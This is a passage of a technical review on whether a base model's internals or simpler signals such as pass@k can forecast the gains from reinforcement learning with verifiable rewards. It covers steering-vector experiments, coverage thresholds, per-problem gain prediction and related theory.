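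$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

Four of the nine reasoning models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), an open project that applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models. Four are DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned from R1's written reasoning. The ninth, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training. The table gives accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500. The last two columns average over MATH500, GSM8K and a set of 1,000 competition problems.

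| Base model | Reasoning model | Base / hybrid / reasoning model on MATH500 | Tokens steered | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | 27% / 36% / 37% | 6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 39% / 55% / 59% | 6% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 64% / 76% / 88% | 6% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 61% / 82% / 96% | 12% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 67% / 68% / 93% | 13% | −2% |
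| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | 32% / 33% / 94% | 15% | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | 63% / 70% / 97% | 14% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 61% / 66% / 98% | 23% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 61% / 66% / 98% | 24% | 20% |

The four pairs trained by reinforcement learning recover 76% of the gap on average. The four distilled pairs recover about 8.5% on average over all three test sets. The headline figure for the distilled models is 11%, which results from either leaving out the third test set or counting QwQ-32B as a fifth pair.

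The percentages for the smallest pairs are less impressive than they look, because ORZ-0.5B beats its base model by only 9 points on MATH500. The three Qwen2.5-32B rows are the most informative, because they share a base model and their reasoning models score within three points of each other. Steering added 21 points with ORZ-32B's categories and timing, but only about 5 with those of R1-Distill-32B or QwQ-32B. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while demonstrations also teach it new ones.

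A different kind of comparison supports the same conclusion. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports running base models on reasoning written by models trained from them. The base model's top-ranked token differed from the text at far more positions when the text came from models trained on demonstrations than from models trained by reinforcement learning.

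Control experiments on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B show that the hybrid needs the right categories, vectors and positions. Choosing a random category at each steered position cut average recovery on two benchmarks from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Using random vectors of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model alone. Steering at random positions cut recovery to 28% for the ORZ-32B hybrid and made the ORZ-1.5B hybrid worse than its base model.

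The reasoning model might also be passing the answer to the base model through its choice of categories. Steering at 12% of the positions in a 400-token answer means choosing among ten categories 48 times, which can convey about 160 bits, more than most numerical answers need. The distilled pairs are good evidence against this, because their base models hardly improve even though their reasoning models steer more often and are at least as accurate as those of the same size in the other pairs.

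It is harder to rule out that a better prompt could have done what steering did. The base model and the hybrid received only the question, while the reasoning model's prompt also included an instruction to work step by step. For ORZ-0.5B on MATH500, 28% of the steered positions fell in the category "Answer Declarations", so part of the gain may come from getting the base model to state an answer at all. Low recovery also doesn't prove that distillation taught the models something new because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, their way of training the vectors may work less well for those pairs.

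The result for QwQ-32B matters when applying these findings to the break of 2024, because DeepSeek's R1 also combined reinforcement learning with demonstrations. The QwQ-32B pair, the only one here with a similar mixture, recovered 20%. An earlier version of *Base models know how to reason, thinking models learn when* drew its conclusion for reasoning models in general. The researchers limited it to reinforcement learning only after testing the two kinds of training separately.

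### A direction that works only after training

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in one of the same pairs, Llama-3.1-8B and the model DeepSeek distilled from it. The distilled model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it changed course. The researchers then had the base model read those answers and recorded its activity at the tenth layer, 8 to 13 tokens before each change of course, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. They subtracted the average activity from these recordings to get a direction. It came entirely from the base model's activity, although the distilled model had written the text.

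Adding the base-model direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, about as often as adding a direction computed from the distilled model's own activity. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The base-model direction did not directly raise the probability of "wait", so its effect passed through later computation. But the base model did not backtrack when the researchers added either direction to it, at any strength they tried.

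Venhoff and colleagues recovered essentially nothing for this same pair, which is compatible with Ward and colleagues' result because the two studies tested different things. Ward and colleagues showed that the base model already represents something that the distilled model uses to trigger backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid experiment tested whether pushing the base model along such directions makes it reason as well as the distilled model. It did not, which fits the base model's failure to backtrack when steered. On this reading, the input to the backtracking mechanism existed before distillation, and distillation connected that input to the behaviour.

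The backtracking experiment has other limits. It covers one pair of models, and counting "wait" and "hmm" would miss any backtracking the base model expressed in other words. Adding random noise to the distilled model also made it write "wait" somewhat more often, so backtracking seems easy to trigger in that model. The direction is active in much of the distilled model's ordinary text, including where no backtracking follows, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that work together, and they don't know what it represents.

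Summaries of this research can make the base model sound more capable than the experiments show. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) infers from the backtracking directions in base models that these models inherently have some reasoning abilities. But if a model has the direction and does not backtrack when researchers amplify it, the model has at most part of the ability to backtrack.

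### How small a change can reproduce the gain

Researchers can also train steering vectors with the same rewards as in RLVR, instead of computing them from a finished reasoning model. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of four models and used reinforcement learning to train only one steering vector per layer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this meant training about 43,000 numbers (28 vectors of 1,536 each) instead of 1.5 billion weights. In 16 comparisons across two mathematics benchmarks, training only the vectors scored higher than full training or within 7 points of it.

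If training needs to change so little, most of the machinery must have been there already. That argument relies on what Sinii and colleagues call a working assumption, that a steering vector can amplify features a network has but cannot create new ones. Much of the improvement they measured may also be the model learning to present its answers properly. They report that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.6% on GSM8K before training and 74% with the vectors, but in Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid experiments the same base model scored 52% before any steering. The two groups used different prompts and grading. Sinii and colleagues accepted only correct answers inside a box in the required notation, whereas Venhoff and colleagues had a language model judge the answers.

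In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) later traced part of the gain to a single word. They trained one vector at a time, each at a single layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full RLVR. No later layers process this vector, so it can only make some tokens more likely than others, and the token it boosted most was "To" at the start of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. The same test on a Llama model, where the most boosted word was "Step", showed a weaker effect.

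Vectors at earlier layers affected more than the opening word, and no single vector matched a full set across all layers. Sinii and colleagues also transferred full sets between related models. A set trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own set, but a set from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the general instruction-tuned model of that size worse. The same directions can therefore have different effects in two models from the same family.

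Other researchers have allowed slightly larger changes. A LoRA adapter adds a small, simple correction to a model's weight matrices, and its smallest form has rank 1. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that rank-1 adapters recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance.

Direct measurements of activity before and after reinforcement learning also show little change. *SAEPO* (2026) describes running the same mathematics and programming text through Qwen3-1.7B-Base and versions trained from it. Of the 1,000 sparse-autoencoder components most often active in the base model, between 94% and 97% were still among the top 1,000 after training. High overlap would be expected if most components track the text itself, because all the models were given identical text. The trained models could still use the same components differently.

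Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied 13 checkpoints from a single RLVR run of OLMo-2-1B. They planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's working and trained probes to detect them from its activity. The probes did about equally well at every checkpoint, scoring between 0.80 and 0.84 for one type of mistake (chance is 0.5). A probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones almost perfectly at the final answer but hardly at all in the reasoning steps. This suggests that the run did not change how the model represents such mistakes. However, the run raised accuracy only from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the earliest checkpoint had already been through 200 steps of RLVR, so the comparison doesn't include the model before RLVR.

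### What the researchers needed from the finished model

Even if the parts of a new ability were already in the base model, that does not necessarily mean a careful researcher could have found them and predicted the result. The best way to test this is to look at the methods used. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had the base model but none of the material in the middle column.

| Study | Taken from the reasoning model or from RLVR itself | Possible with the base model alone |
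|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | The categories, the example answers, the label at each disagreement, and the choice of when and how to steer | Measuring the model's scores and generating its own text |
| Ward and colleagues | The answers that contain backtracking, and the only model in which the direction has its effect | Recording activity on any given text and averaging it |
| Sinii and colleagues (2025) and Sinii and colleagues (2026) | The rewards that shaped the vectors | Testing an opening word such as "To" |

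Some of the missing material had substitutes. A researcher could have collected web text in which people change their minds, had GPT-4o (which is older than o1) label the passages, and computed a similar direction from a base model's activity on them. If the result matched the later experiment, adding this direction to the base model would not have produced backtracking.

A direction with no visible effect in the base model gives no sign that training will later connect it to something. There are also many candidates, since a sparse autoencoder for one layer of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model can have 28,672 components, and training could in principle repurpose any of them. Researchers picked out the backtracking direction because they had already seen reasoning models backtrack.

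Researchers can find some useful directions without a reasoning model. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers found reasoning-related components inside each model they studied and steered along one of them at the first generated token. This raised accuracy on reasoning tasks but added little when the prompt already asked for step-by-step work. Like Wang and Zhou's experiment with ten different first tokens, the steering brought out reasoning that people could already get by asking for it. The effect of "To" is similar, since anyone could have found it by trying different opening words, without looking inside the model.

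Timing is the hardest part to replace. In the hybrid, the reasoning model has to run alongside the base model and process every token, so the experimenters need both sets of weights. The base model's uncertainty does give a hint about where it needs help. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* reports that about 8% of tokens account for most of the gap between a small base model and a stronger reasoning model. These tokens tend to come early, when the model is planning its approach and is most uncertain what to write next. A researcher can measure that uncertainty without a reasoning model, but it doesn't show which option is right.

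A researcher who had the vectors but didn't know when to apply them could have tried steering at different moments and kept the choices that led to correct answers. But that search is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the researcher would have been testing the new method on a small scale rather than predicting its effect from the model's internals.

### The experiment that would settle it

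To show that a base model's internals can forecast the effect of a new training method, researchers would have to publish their predictions before training. They would choose a variety of base models and fix the training recipe. They would then use only the models' weights and activations to predict how much each model's accuracy will rise and which behaviors will become more common, giving a range for each figure. After training the models, they would score the predictions.

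The set has to include models that gain little, because a measure that predicts large gains for every model cannot distinguish between them. The Qwen and Llama models that Gandhi and colleagues trained identically on Countdown are a good example, since Qwen gained much more. The predictions should also beat simpler ones made without interpretability, such as those based on pass rates and likelihoods, as in Duan's *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), or on training data and the results of weaker models, as in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026).

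Howe's forecasts of transitions within a training run are a good template, since the rules were public before the data existed. This discipline matters because four times the results met a condition under which Howe had already committed to abandoning an approach.

Researchers could run the experiment on base models from before o1, but they would now know to look for backtracking and self-correction. A fairer test would use a training method whose results nobody has seen yet. Researchers could start with existing probes, such as those in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which use a model's activity before it starts writing to predict whether it will succeed. Those predictions are about the model with its current weights. The experiment would test whether the same activity also contains information about the model after training.

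Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, though with models that had already been instruction-tuned. They wanted to predict how fine-tuning on 817 worked mathematics problems would affect a model's scores in other subjects. To predict which sparse-autoencoder components the training would change, they put two of the worked solutions in the prompt and noted the 100 components whose activity shifted most. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a list made this way included 57 of the 100 components that changed most during fine-tuning. They then measured how strongly questions and worked solutions from each subject affected the predicted components. This measure had a correlation above 0.7 with the size of the score change in all three models tested.

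This is a prediction from internal activity, made without the fine-tuned model. A probe trained directly on that activity showed no meaningful correlation. The prediction is weaker than the figure suggests because the test used only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes. The researchers could identify those subjects only after training, and leaving out the middle cases tends to raise a correlation. The score predicts the size of the change in performance but not its direction, and performance fell in most subjects.

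When Zhang and colleagues applied the same procedure to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the correlation was low. The worked solutions in the prompt poorly predicted which components reinforcement learning changed, perhaps because the model learns from its own attempts instead. The correlation was strong again when the researchers replaced the predicted components with the ones that had changed most in the finished model.

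## Experiments that predict the effect of new training in advance

Researchers have so far had little success predicting the effects of reinforcement learning from a model's internal activity before training. They have had more success with simpler measurements, such as how often the base model already succeeds or how other models responded to similar training. Some studies of these simpler measurements test a model before training it, while others check how well signals available before training would have predicted results that are already known. The predictions range from whether a run will achieve anything to which individual problems a model will get better at.

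### Whether training gets started

A model can have every skill a solution requires and still never combine them, which leaves RLVR with nothing to reward. Qu (2026) studied this in *Primitives and Paths*, using a task simple enough to teach each skill separately. The task has two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each problem asks for two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and an attempt earns a reward only if every intermediate string is right.

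Qu fine-tuned six versions of each of three small models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. Some versions learned only F and others learned both operations. Qu then also trained some on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two. Qu sampled every version 64 times on each of 150 held-out problems, then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct before and after the reinforcement learning.

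| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
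| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

The models that had learned F and G separately performed each almost perfectly on its own, but none of them solved any held-out problems before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then did not improve the two Qwen models. After training on 100 examples that combined F and G, they succeeded in about one attempt in twenty, which gave reinforcement learning some correct attempts to reinforce.

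Gemma is the exception. Like the others, it had failed every held-out problem, but it went on to solve nearly half of them. Qu later found in the training logs that, before the run began, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If the held-out problems were equally hard, there was about a 64% chance that Gemma would solve none in a sample of 150. Its zero on the held-out test was therefore unsurprising, and a forecaster would have done better to sample from the training problems.

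These results are also relevant to the search for the parts of an ability inside a base model. A researcher looking for the mechanisms for F and G would presumably have found both in all three models, yet two of them gained nothing. Gemma differed from the other two in coverage, the probability that a model already gives to complete correct solutions.

Testing for the separate skills can also miss a skill that a model has. The models that had learned F and then seen 300 combined examples scored between 0% and 1% when Qu asked them to perform G alone, yet some of their complete solutions used G correctly. They had learned to use G only together with F. Qu tested this with prompts rather than by reading internal activity, but a probe trained on isolated examples of a skill could make the same mistake if the model uses that skill only alongside another skill. Qu concedes that the experiments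 do not show that measuring the separate skills improves a forecast based on coverage.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much coverage a run needs. The researchers trained tiny models from scratch on text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. The key can also jam, so one failure is weak evidence that the lock has changed, but after two or three a good player switches to the hammer. Because the researchers generated all the training games, they could make this switch as rare as they liked.

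Their reinforcement learning draws a group of $N$ attempts at each problem. A group can teach the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If $p_i$ is the base model's chance of doing that in one attempt at the problem in group $i$, the expected number of successful groups over the run is

$$E = \sum_i \big[\,1-(1-p_i)^N\,\big],$$

which is pass@N added up over all the groups. About half of the runs learned to switch when $E$ was around 35. With 10 expected groups the share was one in ten, and with 80 it was nine in ten.

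The count explains some results that the total number of attempts does not. When 102,400 attempts were divided into groups of 4, nine runs out of ten learned to switch. When the same number were divided into groups of 256, only one in ten did, because a second success in a group adds little. The researchers also took a switch so rare that no run had learned it and trained for four or eight times as long. Of 20 such runs, 15 succeeded, compared with 15.1 expected from the count. This is weaker evidence than a forecast published beforehand, because the researchers had fitted their curve to all 400 of their runs. However, $E$ itself comes entirely from the base model and the training plan.

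Runs near the threshold nearly always learned the switch for all nine rules in the puzzle or for none, so the number of successes gives only the odds that a particular run will learn it. The threshold also depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the size of the model, so someone planning an untried recipe would know to count successes but not how many are enough.

### Combining skills the model already has

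Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, got a more favourable result from a similar task. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing vowels or doubling every character, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned what each function does. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that nest two functions, and tested it on functions held out of this second stage. The model had never trained on more than two nested functions, but its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three and from 1% to 15% on problems with four.

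Both the training problems and the training method mattered. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy near zero on problems with three or more functions. When the model was instead fine-tuned repeatedly on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems, without reinforcement learning, its accuracy on three-function problems never exceeded 2.6%.

The trained model's lead over the starting model also grew with the number of attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues found in their pass@k tests that the starting model eventually overtook the trained one. On problems with five nested functions, the lead was 4 percentage points at one attempt and about 25 at 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts, as in the earlier work. Yuan and colleagues suspect that other researchers saw little new ability because they trained and tested on problems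 that base models could already solve with enough attempts.

The skill of combining functions carried over to Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to reach a target number. In a model that had already learned the game's basic moves, reinforcement learning on strings alone raised accuracy on three-number problems from about 17% to 35%. A model without those basics failed completely. A forecaster who checked for the basics beforehand would have correctly predicted which model would benefit from the training.

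Other experiments are less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored more than 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but mostly failed on problems that needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this failure to training that never rewarded combining skills. That does not explain the results of *Select and Improve* (2026), which trained models directly on chains of three to five algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped a model that had seen two-part chains during fine-tuning, but not one that had seen only the single parts. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* also traces this ability to fine-tuning, using a program-writing task and models of up to 32 billion weights.

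Differences in coverage could account for much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues' model solved 5% of the three-function problems before reinforcement learning, so it presumably solved more of the two-function problems it was about to train on, whereas Qu's Qwen models solved none. If this explanation is right, two laboratories could teach their models the same separate skills, apply the same reinforcement learning and get opposite results because one model already combined the skills occasionally. Comparing pass rates on the training problems at the start of each run would test this.

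### Reinforcement learning from successive pretraining checkpoints

Coverage grows during pretraining, so the same reinforcement learning should work better from later checkpoints. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints along the way and applied RLVR to each. The experiment combines the two kinds of break in a capability trend, since it applies a new method $M'$ to starting weights $W_0$ taken from different steps $s$ of one training run.

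RLVR worked surprisingly early in pretraining. At 4 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the way through, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Part of this gain may come from learning the question-and-answer format. The checkpoints couldn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers tested them with eight worked examples in the prompt, but tested the RLVR-trained models with none.

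The 18% also comes from a run that went well. For some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the outcome depended on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Bansal and colleagues show two runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint with almost identical training rewards. One improved substantially on GSM8K, while the other barely improved at pass@1 and got worse at pass@32. From 10 billion tokens on, this problem disappeared.

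The two runs started from the same weights. Even the most thorough inspection of that checkpoint would have given the same reading for both, so it could at best have forecast the chance of success. The puzzle runs near the threshold behaved the same way.

The interval from 4 to 10 billion tokens would be a good place to look for a within-run transition, because the model's response to reinforcement learning became dependable there. Bansal and colleagues did not examine the checkpoints' internals, so nobody knows whether a mechanism formed abruptly in that interval or whether correct solutions became common enough. Researchers could save more checkpoints there, run reinforcement learning from each with several seeds, and compare the success rate with both pass@k and internal measurements.

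Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RLVR generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, on both GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. This predicts a model's final score, which is easier than predicting how much it gains. A model with 4 billion weights, pretrained on the same text, scored higher on MATH than the small model both before and after RLVR, but it gained no more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the small model's pretraining made its gain much larger. Pretraining data therefore affected the gain from RLVR more than model size did, at least between these two sizes.

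RLVR's effect on rare solutions also depended on the preceding training. RLVR raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint. After fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The researchers suggest that there was less left to discover because the model had already been trained on solutions to the same questions. They tested only up to 32 attempts, and the curves in Yue and colleagues' experiments often crossed at higher numbers of attempts.

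### Which problems will improve

A developer may also want to know which problems a model will get better at. Duan tested how well signals available before training predict this. The study covers eighteen post-training runs, most published by other groups. Eight started from a Qwen model of 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Duan sampled the models many times on up to 1,532 competition problems and focused on those a base model solved occasionally, in at most about 10% of its attempts.

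If a signal correlates weakly with the gains, it may be a poor signal, or the gains may be largely random. Duan separates these explanations with a noise ceiling. For each base model, the runs are split into two halves, and each half gives an average gain for every problem. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two sets of averages. The reliability of the average over all the runs is then

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r},$$

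and no signal available in advance can be expected to correlate with that average more strongly than $\sqrt{R}$, which is the ceiling. A signal with correlation $\rho$ explains a fraction $\rho^2/R$ of the variance that can be explained at all.

The table gives the correlations with the average gain, for problems to which a larger model had found a correct solution.

| Signal available before training | R1-distilled Qwen | Qwen2.5-Math |
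|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average likelihood the base model gives to the tokens of a correct solution | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Pass rate of a larger model from the same family | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.95 | 0.91 |

For the R1-distilled model, the best signal explains about 30% of the explainable variance ($0.52^2/0.95^2$). For Qwen2.5-Math, the best signal explains 24%. Combining all the signals did no better. The base model's pass rate, the one signal here that requires no second model, explains only about 4% and 10%, respectively.

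This result is compatible with the experiments in which the base model's successes were decisive, because Qu compared models that never succeeded with models that sometimes did, whereas Duan left out the problems that a base model never solved and looked for differences among the rest. Duan also predicted gains rather than final scores. When the target was accuracy after training, the signals explained 54% and 58% of the explainable variance, about twice as much as for gains. A forecaster can therefore use pass@k to judge whether training has any successes to build on, but should not expect it to rank the problems the base model sometimes solves by how much they will improve.

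The gains from one earlier training run predicted those of a new run better than the larger model's pass rate did. Duan compared the new run's gains on each problem with those of a single checkpoint that another group had trained from the same base model. The correlation was 0.52 for the R1-distilled model and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-Math, compared with 0.38 and 0.22 for the larger model's pass rate. (These are correlations with a single run, so they are not comparable with those in the table.) Part of the checkpoint's advantage is an artefact, because both gains subtract the same estimate of the base model's pass rate and share its errors. With separate estimates, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.28 for the checkpoint, and 0.28 and 0.21 for the larger model.

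The gains that different runs share depend on the base model. On 152 problems that both base models sometimes solved, the two models' gains correlated at only 0.25, even though runs from the same base model agreed closely. Labels describing the problems, such as topic, number of steps and need for a key insight, explained 2% of the explainable variance in the R1-distilled model's gains.

This is the most encouraging result for forecasting from a model's internals. Something about each base model reliably affects which problems it will improve on, under training recipes from several groups, and about 70% or more of the predictable variation is still unexplained. Duan's signals all come from sampled answers or token probabilities, not internal activity, so the study doesn't show whether the weights and activations would reveal more. An internal measure would have to beat 0.30 and 0.24 on the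 same problems to show that it adds anything.

Even a perfect forecast of the average gain would leave much of any single run unexplained. The variation shared across independent runs accounted for 28% and 36% of one run's variation across problems. Sampling noise accounted for 5% and 7%, and the rest was specific to that run.

### Predicting from models that others have already trained

Duan's result suggests a general strategy of forecasting the effects of new training from those of earlier training. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses this strategy to predict what a model will become after training on a new reward. The method starts with several copies of the model, each already trained on a different reward.

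The method relies on a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model. Under ideal conditions, training on a reward $r$ multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding rewards therefore multiplies their effects. If training for correctness would triple a response's probability and training for brevity would double it, training on the sum would make it six times as likely, before rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1. In logarithms, with $\pi_0$ for the original model and $\pi_k$ for the copy trained on reward $k$,

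$$\log \pi_{\text{new}} = \log \pi_0 + \sum_k \alpha_k\,(\log \pi_k - \log \pi_0) + \text{constant}.$$

Hamidieh and colleagues estimate the coefficients $\alpha_k$ by scoring a small set of responses with the new reward. They then generate text by combining the models' probabilities token by token, without further training.

On mathematics problems that rewarded both correct answers and a certain response length, the combination came within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy from actual reinforcement learning and within 15 tokens of its average response length. The best single copy could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens.

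The effects of training on rewards that are not a sum of earlier ones are harder to predict. For these, the researchers first compute a score for how well the changes in the existing copies account for the new reward. Of 23 predictions with a high score, 3 failed badly, recovering less than half of the gain in reward and ending no closer to the trained model than the original was. Of 27 with a low score, 15 failed in this way. The method is useful even when many of its predictions are doubtful, because the score helps researchers identify those predictions in advance.

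Across 20 copies of the model trained on different rewards, the changes in output probabilities varied along fewer independent directions than the rewards did. This regularity makes these predictions possible. A researcher who compared only the weights before and after training would have missed it, because the weight changes were nearly at right angles to each other and so seemed to have little in common.

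PoEM varies only the reward and keeps the training problems the same. The language models had at most 1.7 billion weights, and the researchers have not tested whether PoEM predicts side effects that the reward does not measure. PoEM also needs earlier reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting model, so it could not have forecast the results of the first such run.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, use training for a different kind of forecast. They wanted to predict when larger base models would acquire an ability that current ones lack. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more examples move the starting point further. They describe a model's score on a task by

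$$\text{score} = A\,\max\big(E(D)-L,\,0\big)+B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{a}+c,$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss and $D$ the number of fine-tuning examples. The score stays at its floor $B$ until the loss falls below $E(D)$. After fine-tuning small models with various amounts of data, the researchers fit the constants and set $D$ to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. $E(D)$ then estimates the loss at which a model will start to succeed without fine-tuning.

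They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, by fitting the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and checking it against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 nats of the loss where the ability appeared. On GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, they could forecast successfully from models trained with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. On two other language benchmarks, they needed models trained with about half. They also predicted that Meta's Llama 2 series would begin to succeed on APPS, a hard programming benchmark, at around 325 billion weights. Nobody can check this prediction because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

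These forecasts assume that later models differ only in size and amount of data. Snell and colleagues warn that models trained in another way may not have the same abilities at a given loss, and o1 is an example. It has the same loss as GPT-4o, so a formula that uses no property of the model except $L$ predicts the same score for both. The researchers also don't know why fine-tuning shifts the starting point. It might speed up a transition inside the model or bring out something already there, and comparing the internals of models on either side of the shift could help show which.

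### The first run of a new method

Suppose that someone in early 2024 had received a full description of the reinforcement learning behind o1, including its reward, training problems and length. Duan's best predictor and PoEM would not have helped, since both need a model that has already been through similar training. But they could have sampled the base model on the planned training problems to see where the run had successes to reinforce and where it was likely to stall. They could also have used the samples to rank several candidate base models by their probable scores after training, but not to predict the size of the improvement.

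A small trial run would have supplied the missing earlier checkpoint. Duan's results suggest that a short trial on the actual base model would help predict gains on individual problems. A trial on a different, cheaper model may be less informative, because the two base models' gains had so little in common. However, those two models differed in their earlier training and not in size, so the results don't show how well a small model's gains predict those of a large one trained in the same way. Developers who care only about the average score may still get a good estimate from a trial that ranks individual problems badly.

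Duan, Qu, Bansal and colleagues, and Hamidieh and colleagues studied the post-training of language models with at most 4 billion weights. Leading models have much higher coverage on most tasks, so their training should fail to start less often. The remaining questions concern the size of the gain, for which the advance signals are weakest. Most of the evidence also comes from mathematics or artificial puzzles. Reasoning models barely improved on the geography and fiction tests in Epoch AI's comparison, and none of these studies tried to predict which kinds of task would improve so little. To compute pass@k for fiction, a forecaster would first have to decide what counts as a success.

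## What theory says about adding rewards, thinking time and tools

Experiments on small models suggest that reinforcement learning needs a starting model that already succeeds occasionally. They don't show whether this also holds for larger models and untried recipes, so theorists have looked for general limits. Their results cover the three additions behind the reasoning models: rewards for checked answers, longer thinking, and tools. In the notation $C = f(W, R, T, Q)$, rewards change the weights $W$, longer thinking changes how the model is run, $R$, and tools change $T$. Inspecting the old weights therefore misses the change in $W$ in the first case, in $R$ in the second, and in $T$ in the third.

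### Rewards for checked answers

A better predictor of text is not always a better starting point for post-training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain this with a quantity that they call the coverage profile. Let $\pi$ be a source of good answers and $\hat\pi$ the pretrained model. For $N$ attempts, the profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

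This is the share of the source's answers that the model gives at least $N$ times less often than the source does, so a low value means good coverage. Suppose each of 100 problems has one acceptable proof, which the source always gives. If the model writes that proof more than once in 1,000 attempts on 90 of the problems, and less often on the other 10, then $\mathrm{Cov}_{1000}$ is 0.1. A developer who draws about 1,000 attempts at each problem and keeps the best, a procedure called best-of-$N$, will still fail on most of those 10. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ to work.

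Up to a constant, pretraining loss is the average logarithm of the same ratio, and a few extreme cases can dominate an average. Suppose the right answer is 0 except for one time in 1,000, when it is 1. A sample of 500 examples will probably contain no 1, and a simple model fitted to it will then give 1 a probability of zero. That model's expected loss is infinite, even though it covers 99.9% of cases. When Chen, Huang and colleagues trained models on a graph puzzle, coverage sometimes got worse while the loss kept improving. Two base models with the same loss may therefore differ in how much reinforcement learning can improve them.

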